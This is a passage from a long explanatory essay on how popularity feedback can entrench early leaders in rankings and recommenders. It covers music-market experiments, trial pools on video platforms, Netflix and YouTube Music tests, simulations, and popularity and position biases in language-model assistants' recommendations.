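Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, analysed a ranking of this kind for markets where people try a product before deciding whether to buy it. They use "quality" for the chance that someone who tries a product then buys it, and "appeal" for its pull on people who have not yet tried it. Both contribute to appeal in the sense of a share of blind choices. Their software ranks by quality alone, and customers can also see how many people have bought each product. The chance that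 product $i$ makes the next sale is proportional to

$$v_i\,(A_i + d_i)\,q_i$$

where $v_i$ is the attention its place gets, $A_i$ is its initial pull, $d_i$ is its sales so far and $q_i$ is its quality.

This is proportional attachment with a fitness of $v_i q_i$. Ranking by quality puts the best product in the most visible place, so that product has both the highest $q$ and the highest $v$. Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved that its market share then approaches 100 percent with certainty, whatever happened early on. The position effect also increases expected sales under this ranking, because it draws attention to better products. Popularity ranking instead gives the most visible place to whichever product is most popular so far.

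The proof assumes that the software has accurate data on each product's quality, and that quality is a single number for the whole market. A monopoly is a good outcome only under the second assumption, because where tastes differ, many people would prefer something other than the overall winner. In this model, the policy removes entrenchment but gives one product the whole market.

Abeliuk and colleagues tested ranking by quality in their experiment with science stories. For each of four policies, they ran four separate worlds of about 100 people. They measured a story's quality as the proportion of its readers who recommended it, and the software updated this figure after every visit. In some worlds, people also saw bars comparing the number of recommendations for each story.

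| Order | Popularity bars | Leading story's average share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

Under popularity ranking, a different story came first in each of the four worlds. In two of them, the winner was a lower-quality story that had received the first recommendation. Quality ranking used the same popularity bars, but one of two high-quality stories won in every world, so the order probably explains the difference. Comparing the two policies without bars also shows that changing the order can raise concentration when people see no sign of popularity.

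However, the experiment's design favored quality ranking in one respect. The software estimated quality from data pooled across all the worlds, and every quality-ranked world used the same order at any given moment. The results of these worlds would therefore have been more alike than those of the popularity-ranked worlds even if the estimates had been wrong. A real platform has data from only one world. The estimates were also rough. Even by the end, each story had only about 160 readings and the typical error was about 4 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst stories was only about 15 points.

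Burghardt and colleagues designed a method that needs only one world. From their experiment they estimated how often people pick the first answer because of its position and how often they guess. Their software adjusts for both when it infers from past choices which answer is better, then puts that answer first. If people behave as the model assumes, the better answer always ends up on top, whereas popularity ranking guarantees this only when the difference in quality is large enough. In simulations where the model did not match behaviour, the method still did at least as well as ranking by popularity or by the latest choice. They worked this out only for two options.

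### Partly random ranking

A platform can also show some items higher than their popularity warrants, instead of correcting the clicks. In the joke-site trial by Pandey and colleagues, which was designed to resemble a web search engine, this raised the proportion of "funny" votes by about 60 percent. Each of the two groups of visitors had its own popularity ranking of 1,000 jokes and quotations. After at most 30 days, each item was replaced by a new one of equal quality with no votes. For one group, the software inserted all the items that nobody had yet viewed, starting at position 21, in a different random order for each visitor. The researchers counted votes only in the last 15 of the 45 days, when all the original items had gone.

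The comparison is encouraging but less precise than one would expect from 962 participants. Visitors within a group influenced each other through the ranking, so the trial amounts to one run of each policy. The strict ranking also put new items at an unusual disadvantage. Many items had the same number of votes, and the software listed the older ones first, so new items appeared below many others. The site also told visitors that the funniest items came first, so a high position acted as a recommendation as well as making an item more visible.

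Based on simulations, Pandey and colleagues recommend giving about one in ten places in the results to randomly chosen pages that nobody has seen, starting at the first or second result. Promoting more pages would help good newcomers sooner but take more visits away from pages already known to be good. The benefit was largest where pages lasted a long time, but it disappeared where there were so many visits that people found the good pages anyway.

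A little randomness helps less when people have already seen an item but it is stuck behind a worse one. The 2022 paper by Analytis and colleagues shows that the order still settles if some visitors see a random list, and that the same orders can last if few do. In the two-item example, suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of visitors see the items in random order and the rest see A first. Per 10,000 visitors, A gets $300 - 75\varepsilon$ clicks and B gets $225 + 112.5\varepsilon$. B gets more clicks than A only if $\varepsilon$ is above 0.4, so if 10 percent of visitors saw random lists, B would stay below A.

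Those 10 percent are more useful as a source of information. Among people who see a random order, B gets 60 percent of the clicks, whatever the order of the main list. After about 1,800 such visitors, or 18,000 visitors in all, B would have more of these clicks than A about 98 percent of the time. Software that ranked by those clicks alone could then put B first for everyone.

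## Recommenders trained on engagement

In the two-item example, ranking by clicks per look would have put the better item first. An engagement-trained recommender makes a similar estimate for each user. On YouTube's Home page, for example, a video's rank depends on how well it has performed and how relevant it is to the viewer, and the page mixes in some new videos.

Personalised ranking shows different users different orders, so an item is entrenched when an early lead keeps it above others that the same users would prefer. Suppose 60 percent of listeners prefer song B and 40 percent prefer song A. A popularity list shows one of these groups its second choice first. A recommender that predicted everyone's taste correctly would put B on top for 60 percent of listeners and A on top for the rest. A could then keep 40 percent of the top slots forever without being entrenched, because it would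 appear above B only for people who like it more.

Extra exposure can also lower an item's rank. Suppose a song gets 100 plays from its first 1,000 impressions (an impression is one showing to one user) and only 20 from the next 1,000. Its total rises to 120, but its play rate falls from 10 to 6 percent. The extra impressions help it in a list ordered by total plays but hurt it in a ranking by estimated play rate. When items are ranked by rate, an early leader's protection comes from the recommender having plenty of data about it and very little about newcomers, rather than from its play count.

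### How scarce data favours established items

Suppose users click an established item 10 percent of the time, and the recommender has enough data to know this. A new item's true rate is 15 percent, but nobody has seen it yet, so the recommender starts from what it knows about new items in general. Let that starting point be a Beta(1, 19) distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate. It has the same effect as 20 imaginary impressions with one click, so the first estimate is 5 percent. After $n$ real impressions and $k$ real clicks, the estimate is

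$$\frac{1+k}{20+n}$$

Two clicks in 10 impressions bring this to exactly 10 percent, so the new item needs three clicks to overtake the established one, but it gets 1.5 on average. The table also shows a new item that is only slightly better than the established one.

| Trial impressions | Clicks needed to overtake | Chance of overtaking, true rate 15% | Chance of overtaking, true rate 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
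| 10 | 3 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 12 | 84% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 102 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Part of the problem is luck, because ten impressions are too few to judge an item reliably. The rest comes from the recommender's cautious starting estimate. If it used the raw click rate instead, the better item would need only two clicks in ten impressions to overtake, which would happen 46 percent of the time.

The cautious rule does spare users some bad recommendations, though. A typical new item, with a true rate of 5 percent, would pass the raw-rate rule about 9 percent of the time but the cautious rule only 1 percent of the time. The cautious rule also holds back good new items. If Beta(1, 19) describes new items correctly, about 14 percent of them are better than the established item, but only 3 percent would overtake it after ten impressions and 11 percent after 100.

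If the software always shows the item with the highest estimate, a newcomer that fails its trial gets no more impressions, so its estimate never changes. A better item can therefore stay out of sight permanently after one unlucky trial, even though the software never compares totals. This is harsher than the popularity-ordered list, where the second-place item kept collecting clicks.

Many recommenders reduce this effect by exploring, which means showing some items in order to learn about them. One method scores each item by the top of the plausible range for its click rate, so an item with little data can still score high. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) points out that if a new item doesn't gather positive responses quickly enough, even the top of its range falls below the level needed for selection. The paper proposes that creators buy impressions that give the platform's model as much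 information as possible. That may rescue good items, but it also means that a creator's budget can affect which items continue to be recommended.

The position effect can further reduce a new item's chance of overtaking. Suppose the trial impressions all come from low slots, where people click half as often, and the software doesn't correct for this. The new item's apparent click rate is then 7.5 percent, and its chance of overtaking after 100 impressions falls from 84 to 7 percent. Longer trials only make the wrong estimate more certain.

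### Trial pools on video platforms

Video platforms run trials of this kind on a large scale. In *Rene’s Top Five on YouTube*, Ritchie (2024), YouTube's creator liaison, explained why a Short (a brief vertical video) often gets a few hundred or thousand views and then almost none. The early views test how the audience responds. A Short that does worse than others in the feed won't get many more views, although it may take off on another day, while one that does as well or better may reach millions. Todd Sherman, the head of Shorts, called the first viewers a "seed audience" in an interview quoted in ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm*.

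People in the industry call this system a traffic pool. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes a version in which a new video goes first to about 100 people. If it does better than the average for similar items, it moves on to about 500, and then to larger pools. These numbers are illustrative. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that also uses stages of about 100 and 500 impressions, but those are modelling choices, not any platform's published thresholds.

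Nearly all the risk to a good newcomer comes from the first pool. If the 15 percent item gets through its first 100 impressions, it has a better than 99 percent chance of still being ahead of the established item after another 500. Larger pools later can't help the 16 percent of such items that drop out in the first.

Trial pools also magnify differences in appeal. In a theoretical model by Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, a new item's expected exposure is

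$$m + H\,P(\mu)$$

where $m$ is the number of trial impressions, $H$ is the further exposure that an item gets if it passes, and $P(\mu)$ is the chance of passing with a true success rate of $\mu$. Suppose the trial lasts 100 impressions and the prize is 100,000 more. With the pass mark of 12 clicks, an item with a true rate of 15 percent can expect about 84,000 impressions and one with a rate of 10 percent about 30,000. A 1.5-fold advantage in appeal becomes a 2.8-fold advantage in exposure. These are averages, however, and any one item gets either 100 impressions or 100,100.

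ShareChat, an Indian platform with more than 180 million monthly users, guarantees every new post some exposure. *Crafting Tomorrow* (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, 2024) reports that the platform receives about two million posts a day and reserves slots in users' feeds to give each a fixed number of early views. The recommender also needs a first guess about who might like a post. ShareChat tested three kinds: a random guess, the average profile of posts in the same genre with at least 10,000 views, and a prediction from the post's own images, text and sound. The genre average directs a new post to people who liked earlier hits, so it is a sensible start only for a post that resembles those hits.

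*SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) describes a test at Meta that showed new videos first to people connected with the creator, then to users who resembled those who had responded well. This increased the distribution of new videos by 36 percent without lowering the rate at which viewers engaged with them. The method targets a new video's first viewers better, but it may also favour creators who already have many contacts.

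Another option is to rely less on clicks. When the fashion retailer Zalando launched a video feed, its engineers trained one model on viewers' responses to the videos. In a live test, that model brought only modest gains in engagement, concentrated attention heavily on popular videos and favoured short ones, so the company didn't adopt it. Dzhoha, Mirylenka and colleagues (2025) report in *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* that a second model, which matched the images in each video to the products a user had looked at, reduced both biases. The number of videos watched at least halfway rose by 50 percent (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 78 percent). A model that judges videos by their content can rank a new one before it has any clicks, though Zalando had the advantage of detailed shopping data about the same users.

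Every trial takes up viewers' time, and Zou and Xu argue that AI-made videos will overload the system. If uploads grow tenfold but total trial impressions stay the same, each new item gets 10 impressions instead of 100. In the earlier example, this cuts the better item's chance of overtaking from 84 to 18 percent. In Zou and Xu's toy model, which has three pools, 5 percent of uploads are good at the start. If only mediocre uploads multiply, the top pool stays almost entirely good up to a threefold increase in total uploads. Good videos make up about 12 percent of that pool at a tenfold increase and about 0.1 percent at a hundredfold increase. If good videos multiply just as fast, their share still falls to about 10 percent at a hundredfold increase.

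The model shows only that trials can fail in this way. Zou and Xu make videos for a living, and they based the hundredfold figure on how many their own team could produce without checking quality. Their model also assumes that the platform learns about new uploads only by showing them to people, whereas models like Zalando's can screen them before anyone sees them. Zou and Xu reply that such screening can remove bad videos but can't determine whether a competent one is worth watching.

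Evidence from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, suggests that a feed can concentrate views heavily on a few videos without always favouring the same creators. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compares Kuaishou with Bilibili, where videos tend to be longer, and finds that views are divided more unequally among videos on Kuaishou. But the rank of a single creator's videos also varies more there, and creators whose videos usually rank low are more likely to have a hit. Trial pools might explain this, since they give each new video its own chance, but the two platforms differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those differences.

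### Popular titles as the default

Scarce data can favour popular items even after the trial stage. A recommender may know that a film is popular in general but not whether a particular viewer would enjoy a less popular one more. In that case the popular film is the safer guess. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, describe this with a simple model. The recommender scores title $j$ for viewer $i$ as

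$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\alpha_j\sigma^2}{1+\alpha_j\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the title's general popularity and $\eta_{ij}$ is a noisy signal of how much more or less than average this viewer would like it. The weight $w_j$, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the recommender relies on that signal. The weight depends on how much tastes vary, $\sigma^2$, and on the signal's precision, $\alpha_j$, which is the amount of data about the title multiplied by the quality of the algorithm.

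Suppose a hit has a general popularity of 1, a moderately popular title has 0, and $\sigma^2$ is 1. One viewer likes the hit as much as the average person does but likes the other title 2 points more than average, so the hit is worth 1 to this viewer and the other title is worth 2. Assume the signals happen to be correct. If the precision for the moderately popular title is 0.5, the weight is one third and the title scores 0.67, so the recommender shows the hit. If the precision is 2, the weight is two thirds and the title scores 1.33, so the recommender shows the title instead. Raising the precision from 0.5 to 2 requires four times as much data about the title, or an algorithm that extracts four times as much information from the same data.

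The model predicts that as a recommender improves, moderately popular titles benefit first and niche titles last. A crude recommender shows everyone the hits. As it improves, it first learns to identify the viewers who would prefer moderately popular titles, because those titles have a fair amount of data and many potential fans.

Netflix tested this in a holdback experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the period. The changes included new ways of training the ranking model and of weighting plays and ratings, but none targeted titles by popularity.

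Aridor and colleagues divided titles into the top 5 percent, the middle 45 percent and the bottom 50 percent by number of plays during the test. The updated recommender moved attention from the top group to the middle one and hardly changed the bottom group's share. The HHI fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. Plays may have changed less because viewers also search for titles and continue series they have already started.

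Viewers in the updated group watched 0.37 percent more hours and played 1.2 percent more distinct titles. They also watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter. These gains are small, but they came from about two months of routine work on a system that Netflix had been improving for two decades. They suggest that the older version had been showing popular titles to some people who would have preferred something else. However, the share of titles that viewers watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively, so the average title played was not clearly a better match. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to start extra titles they cared less about.

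The experiment is good evidence that improving a recommender can reduce concentration, but much weaker evidence about entrenchment. It compares two versions of a personalised recommender, so it can't show what viewers would have watched without one. It also doesn't follow early leaders, and its results count a title in the top 5 percent as a hit whether it deserved its place or owed it to a lucky first week. Any feedback from a title's popularity across all of Netflix would have affected both groups, so the comparison could miss it. All the authors worked at Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its recommendations serve viewers well.

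### Six attempts to help new and unfamiliar music

YouTube Music has tested six ways of weakening feedback in its recommender. The model that ranks its homepage learns continuously from the past four weeks of impressions and responses. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues explain in *Breaking the Loop* (2026) that this favours songs people have already played over new releases and older music they haven't heard. The company tested each method separately for two weeks, with millions of visitors a day. The table shows the statistically significant changes in engagement. New releases are less than a week old, and the company also measured them over their first day.

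| Change to the recommender | New releases, first day | New releases, first week | Music new to the listener | Whole homepage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of new releases | – | – | – | −0.3% |
| Mix items of different ages | – | – | – | – |
| Give recent days more weight in training | – | – | +0.9% | – |
| Correct for position | – | −3.4% | +4.7% | – |
| Raise the scores of items with uncertain estimates | +7.8% | +3.3% | – | – |
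| Give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.3% | – | −1.5% | −0.4% |

Raising the scores of new releases sharply increased their impressions in the first days, but impressions then dropped sharply and returned to normal. Ranganathan and colleagues give two reasons. The boosted items got more impressions but not proportionally more engagement, so the next round of training lowered their predicted scores. Separate homepage rules demote items that many people see without clicking, and these rules act faster than retraining. The test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

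This result counts against the simplest version of the entrenchment argument, in which any extra exposure leads to still more, because the feedback cancelled an artificial advantage within days. But it cancelled useful help for newcomers as well as undeserved leads, and established songs kept their advantage.

To correct for position, the engineers added a small network during training that estimated how much an item's position and the type of app affected clicks. They removed it when ranking items for users so that the score would reflect only the item. Of the six changes, this one took the largest share of impressions away from the top 1 percent of items, and it gave the bottom 20 percent of items 9.2 percent more impressions. But it hurt new releases, because those by famous artists lost the benefit of popularity bias and new songs in general still lacked the data to score highly.

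Engagement across the homepage did not change significantly after the correction. If many better songs had been ranked below worse ones, one might expect the correction to have raised it. The result suggests that the more obscure music appealed to listeners about as much as the popular music it replaced. The evidence is weak, because other parts of the system were still tuned to the old scores, and two weeks may be too short for listeners to find new favourites.

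Exploration brought the largest gains for new releases. The engineers added a component that estimated how uncertain the model was about each item, then raised the scores of the most uncertain ones. This reduced the variety of artists by about 1 percent. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from exploration. Adding the component without using its output raised first-day engagement with new releases by 5.3 percent, compared with 7.8 percent when the output affected the ranking. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these figures overlap, and Ranganathan and colleagues can't fully explain why an unused component helped at all.

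Using the same estimates in training instead of ranking helped only on the first day and reduced engagement with music that was new to the listener. Combining this change with the position correction in a one-week test moved still more impressions to obscure items, but left engagement with first-week releases 3.4 percent below normal. In these tests, promoting new items and promoting little-known ones were separate problems, and no single change solved both without making something else worse.

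### Simulations of repeated retraining

Two weeks or 60 days is short for a feedback loop, so researchers also simulate longer periods. In 2009 Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar described how a recommender could lead each person to more varied products while concentrating total sales on fewer of them. In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated recommenders that learned from behaviour they had already influenced, and found that users became more alike without getting more of what they liked. These studies describe the problem, but their algorithms are much older than those on today's large platforms.

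A recommender can increase the variety each person hears while concentrating plays on fewer songs overall. Suppose ten listeners each play a different song ten times. Every song has 10 percent of plays, and the HHI is 1,000. A recommender then introduces everyone to the same eleventh song, and each listener splits their ten plays equally between it and their old favourite. Each person now hears two songs instead of one, but the new song has 50 percent of all plays and the HHI rises to 2,750.

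Barlacchi and colleagues looked for this pattern in their two-year retraining simulation. They compared eight recommendation algorithms using records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. At the end of each simulated month, they retrained the recommender on the choices made so far. They also varied how often people followed recommendations, from never to always.

On the Amazon data, one algorithm raised the Gini coefficient of total purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. When people followed its recommendations 80 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose 36 percent, while purchases of every other item in the researchers' example fell, in one case by 86 percent. By contrast, an algorithm that recommended items similar to a user's past purchases sent more buyers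 to niche products. On the Last.fm data, the concentration of total plays changed only slightly in either direction, while each person's listening became much more evenly spread.

The study measured how equally people divided their plays among the artists they listened to. This measure can improve without people discovering new artists. With one algorithm, most of the improvement on Last.fm came from listeners dividing their plays more equally among artists they already knew.

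Individual variety also fell over time in every simulation, however often people followed recommendations. The recommender can't be the only cause, because the simulated people already favoured familiar and popular items when choosing without it. Of the items they considered on their own, 40 percent were the most popular overall and 40 percent were ones they had often chosen before. The differences between algorithms are therefore better evidence of the recommender's effect than the general decline is.

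The ranking rule mattered even more in the social network simulation by Morini and colleagues. Ranking by reactions left fewer than 2 percent of posts visible. Under collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users have liked, 99.7 percent of posts reached somebody, and the Gini coefficient of exposure was 0.19, compared with 0.99 under ranking by reactions. Early reactions had almost no correlation with later exposure. Combining several signals, including recency, topic and whether the user followed the author, gave a coefficient of 0.46.

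Having followers gave creators a different kind of advantage. When 60 percent of each feed came from accounts the user followed, and the feed ranked posts by reactions, about three-quarters of posts reached someone. But exposure among creators was about as unequal as under site-wide popularity ranking, and the extra exposure went mainly to the creators with the most connections.

Morini and colleagues warn that their result for collaborative filtering doesn't rule out popularity bias in real systems. Because users reacted at random and posts disappeared after 72 hours, the algorithm had no lasting pattern of popularity to learn. Barlacchi and colleagues started from real purchases, which were already unequal. The algorithm that raised the Gini coefficient to 0.95 there was also a form of collaborative filtering.

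## Recommendations made by language-model assistants

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a good moisturiser gets a short answer naming a few products instead of a feed to scroll through. Assistants like this run on language models, which learn to produce text from an enormous body of existing writing. Popularity can help a product or paper get into the answer because its name may be common in that writing or in the web pages the assistant looks up before answering.

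Recommendations influence later ones less directly in an assistant than in a feed trained on clicks, because they must first lead to a purchase, a citation or a new piece of writing. New web pages can affect an assistant's answers once its searches find them, but the knowledge stored in the model changes only when its developer retrains it.

Suppose brand A has 60 percent of the mentions in a model's training text, brand B has 40 percent, and the assistant always names A. If one buyer in ten follows the assistant and the rest split 60 to 40, A's share of sales is 64 percent. If people then write about the brands in proportion to sales, and that writing makes up a quarter of the next model's training text, A's share of mentions rises to only 61 percent. A sales counter would have shown the full rise to 64 percent immediately.

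### Well-known brands

In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), Monaco, Lenti and Pierri put 80 Italian shopping questions to three AI search engines and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for it on Google. The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the engines search the web made almost no difference. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. This may be because models search for names they learned in training. On travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search included 45 percent of the most popular brands that it later named in its answers, but only 7 percent of the least popular.

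These figures compare brands with one another, and shoppers also choose popular brands more often. They don't show that assistants favour famous brands more than people or ordinary search engines do.

In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked 0.44 places lower under an invented brand and product name than under the real ones. But it did not rank significantly higher under a better-known real brand than under a lesser-known one when it belonged to neither, so a brand's being recognized at all may matter more here than how well known it is.

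Brand names have the most influence when products are otherwise hard to tell apart. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three models ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials. In a further test, an invented brand won half the time when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher, its price was 7 percent lower, or it had 1.6 times as many reviews. A preference this weak can hold back a better product only if the assistant's information about the two products is almost identical. The number of reviews is a greater obstacle, because a new brand starts with none and an established one may have thousands.

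*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little connection between how prominently six models recommended a brand and a standard measure of how readily it comes to mind. The study listed the main competitors in five product categories before asking the models for recommendations. L.L.Bean jackets and Craftsman drills never appeared, although both brands are large and well established. However, Google search interest did predict prominence, with a correlation of 0.63. Monaco and colleagues also used Google searches, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

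More detailed requests can lead models to recommend neglected brands. When the prompts described a specific buyer's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35 percent of lists and L.L.Bean in 5 percent. When the prompts used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81 and 88 percent. The models had information about both brands but seldom named them unless the prompt steered them toward those brands.

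### Highly cited papers

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' citations directly with those of human authors. The researchers removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. All the papers had come out after the models' training ended. The models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors had cited for the same purpose. The gap was much smaller when the sentence contrasted or disagreed with the cited work, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

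The comparison probably overstates the difference. The models were given only the sentences on either side of the gap and a few details about the paper, while the human authors knew their whole argument. The analysis also excluded references that matched no known publication, 18 to 60 percent of each model's suggestions. If models reproduce the details of famous papers more accurately, this filter would remove more of their citations of obscure ones.

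Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for every model. This human bias can favour insiders, so an assistant without it could help a researcher who has few connections while disadvantaging one who has few citations.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found that the genuine references from ten models had median citation counts from about 360 to more than 1,100, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. But the prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work, so good answers should have high counts.

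Published papers show a different pattern. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares authors before and after they started using language models, with non-users as a control group. The works that adopters cited were about 0.4 years newer and slightly less cited. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also reports that papers written with help from language models cite more references from a wider range of topics.

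These findings can be consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, because authors decide which suggestions to keep, and many may use a model only to polish their prose. Dunivin and Smaldino propose that researchers use assistants to request less popular or very recent papers and to adjust a search engine's settings accordingly.

### AI search and less popular websites

AI search often draws on less popular websites than ordinary search does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, were significantly less likely than ordinary Google Search to retrieve popular sites. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), more than 40 percent of the links in AI Overviews were outside the top 100 ordinary results. However, the median site cited by a GPT model with a search tool was more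 popular than the median site in ordinary results.

Citations can still be concentrated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a small group of sites, led by Wikipedia, that AI search engines cite repeatedly, and many others that they rarely cite.

An engine that cites a wider range of sites doesn't necessarily recommend a wider range of products, because obscure sites can also recommend famous brands. In 36 percent of the brand mentions that Monaco and colleagues checked against the engines' sources, the brand's name appeared only on other organisations' pages.

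### Whether models share favourites

Assistants' preferences would partly cancel out across the market if each assistant favoured a different brand. Żatuchin (*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, 2026) put 250 questions about five industries to three systems, five times each. The brand named most often was the same for all three systems on 57 percent of questions in February 2026 and 61 percent in September, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. About a fifth of the questions mentioned brands, which probably raised agreement. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

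Longer lists of recommendations overlap less. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who work at a marketing firm, compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on 215 commercial prompts in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*. Of the brands recommended by either company's models, only about 35 percent were recommended by both, compared with 50 to 61 percent for two runs of the same model. When neither company's models recommended a brand, it had not come up in the model's searches or answer at all in about 96 percent of cases. Models may therefore agree on the leader and overlook the same obscure brands while choosing differently among those in between.

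### How much order sways shopping agents

Some assistants also choose what to buy. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent choosing between two products picked the first one in 56 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when the listings gave it little reason to prefer either. This is a stronger preference for the first option than Burghardt and colleagues found in people, although the task was different.

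By a rough calculation, even the 65 percent lean could not keep a worse product at the top of a list sorted by sales if about 64 percent or more of agents would choose its rival when the order was random.

Longer displays can produce larger position effects. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77 percent of the time. But *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row. A seller whose lead depended on the old preference could suddenly lose that lead after such an update.

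When a proposal arrives can matter more than where the seller ranks in search results. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the order of search results usually had a modest effect, but agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time. This favors the fastest seller, who may not be the most popular.

### From a preference to a feedback loop

The brand and citation tests measure how often a model names an item, given how well known the item is today. A feedback loop also requires that those recommendations make the item more popular and that the extra popularity affect later recommendations.

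Repeating a test after some months can show that recommendations persist, but this is not enough to show feedback. In Żatuchin's study, brands' shares in February and September had a rank correlation of 0.994. However, both rounds requested the same model versions, and two of the three systems had no web access, so market changes between the rounds could not have affected those two systems' answers.

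*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) documents a steep rise since mid-2024 in references to nonexistent papers, scattered thinly across many manuscripts. This suggests that researchers publish some model-generated references without checking them, and later models may learn from those references. The rise doesn't show that famous papers gain citations this way.

The feedback loop may be shorter in software, where programmers can publish generated code that later models learn from. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) proposes such a loop and cites tests in which models chose Python for 58 percent of performance-critical tasks, although languages such as Rust may suit those tasks better. These tests, too, measured a preference at one point in time.

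In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) did simulate repeated feedback, but of a different kind. Over 20 rounds, a model rewrote web pages to resemble those that a second model ranked highest. The correlation between a page's resemblance to the winning pages and its quality fell in all six subject areas, by 0.07 on average. The ranking model never changed and took no account of popularity, so this is evidence about writing for the ranker rather than cumulative advantage.

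### A simulated freight market

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market that responded to language models' choices. Fifty shippers each had one load to send every day for 30 days. For each load, a model ranked three of 20 trucking companies. If its first choice was full, the load went to the second, and then to the third. Companies raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity, and each delivery generated a review.

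On the first day, the most-requested company drew between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. There had been no feedback yet, so this concentration came from the models' shared preferences. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the favourite's share then fell from 74 to about 12 percent as its price rose to the maximum allowed.

Limited capacity explains much of the fall. The average load was 16 tons and the average company could carry 52 tons a day, so if it got 37 requests, it could take only about three. The rest went to rivals, which then collected reviews of their own. One newcomer had a true reliability of 0.90 but started with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews. It delivered 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84.

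Prices also helped spread demand. A company's price rose each day by 10 percent of its excess demand, so demand at eleven times capacity would double the price overnight, up to the maximum. Ezaki and colleagues also tried slower price changes and found that the favourite still ended with about 15 to 17 percent of first choices. They conclude that full trucks spread the demand and that prices determine how fast it spreads. But even at the slowest setting, the same excess would raise the price by about 20 percent a day, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of prices from that of full trucks.

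During the correction, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and shippers' net benefit halved. The top three companies' share of recent first choices fell from 79 to 42 percent on average, still well above the 18 percent that random choice would give. In some runs it stayed above 60 percent. Showing each company's remaining capacity prevented much of the initial crowding and doubled shippers' net benefit.

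Full trucks and rising prices shrink deserved leads as well as lucky ones, so their effect is not quite self-correction. With one set of companies, for example, the first-day favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable ones. Each run used a different set of companies, so the simulation can't show whether different early luck would have produced a different winner.

This limit on popularity doesn't apply to songs, videos and papers. One more play costs almost nothing, nobody has to be turned away, and a subscriber pays the same for a hit as for an obscure track. In the café example, A stayed ahead with 20 plays a day while B, the better song, got 15. If A could serve only 12 listeners a day and the other eight played B instead, B would get 23 plays to A's 12 and overcome A's ten-play head start on the first day. Physical products are somewhere in between, because a popular moisturiser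 can sell out, but only until the manufacturer makes more.

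## Attention that users bring themselves

In the basic preferential attachment models, every new choice depends on existing popularity. On a platform, people also search for things by name, open channels they subscribe to, follow links from other sites and look up artists they already know or have just read about in the news. Their tastes differ, so no single item is best for everybody, and most items become less appealing over time. The fourth premise of the entrenchment argument is that none of this undoes an early lead.

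### How much self-directed attention is enough

In the two-item list, A is the less appealing item, yet it draws 4/7 of clicks when the list puts it first. Among people who choose without the list, it draws 2/5. Suppose a fraction $f$ of all clicks comes through the list and the rest are self-directed. While A leads, its share of all clicks is

$$\frac{4}{7}f + \frac{2}{5}(1-f)$$

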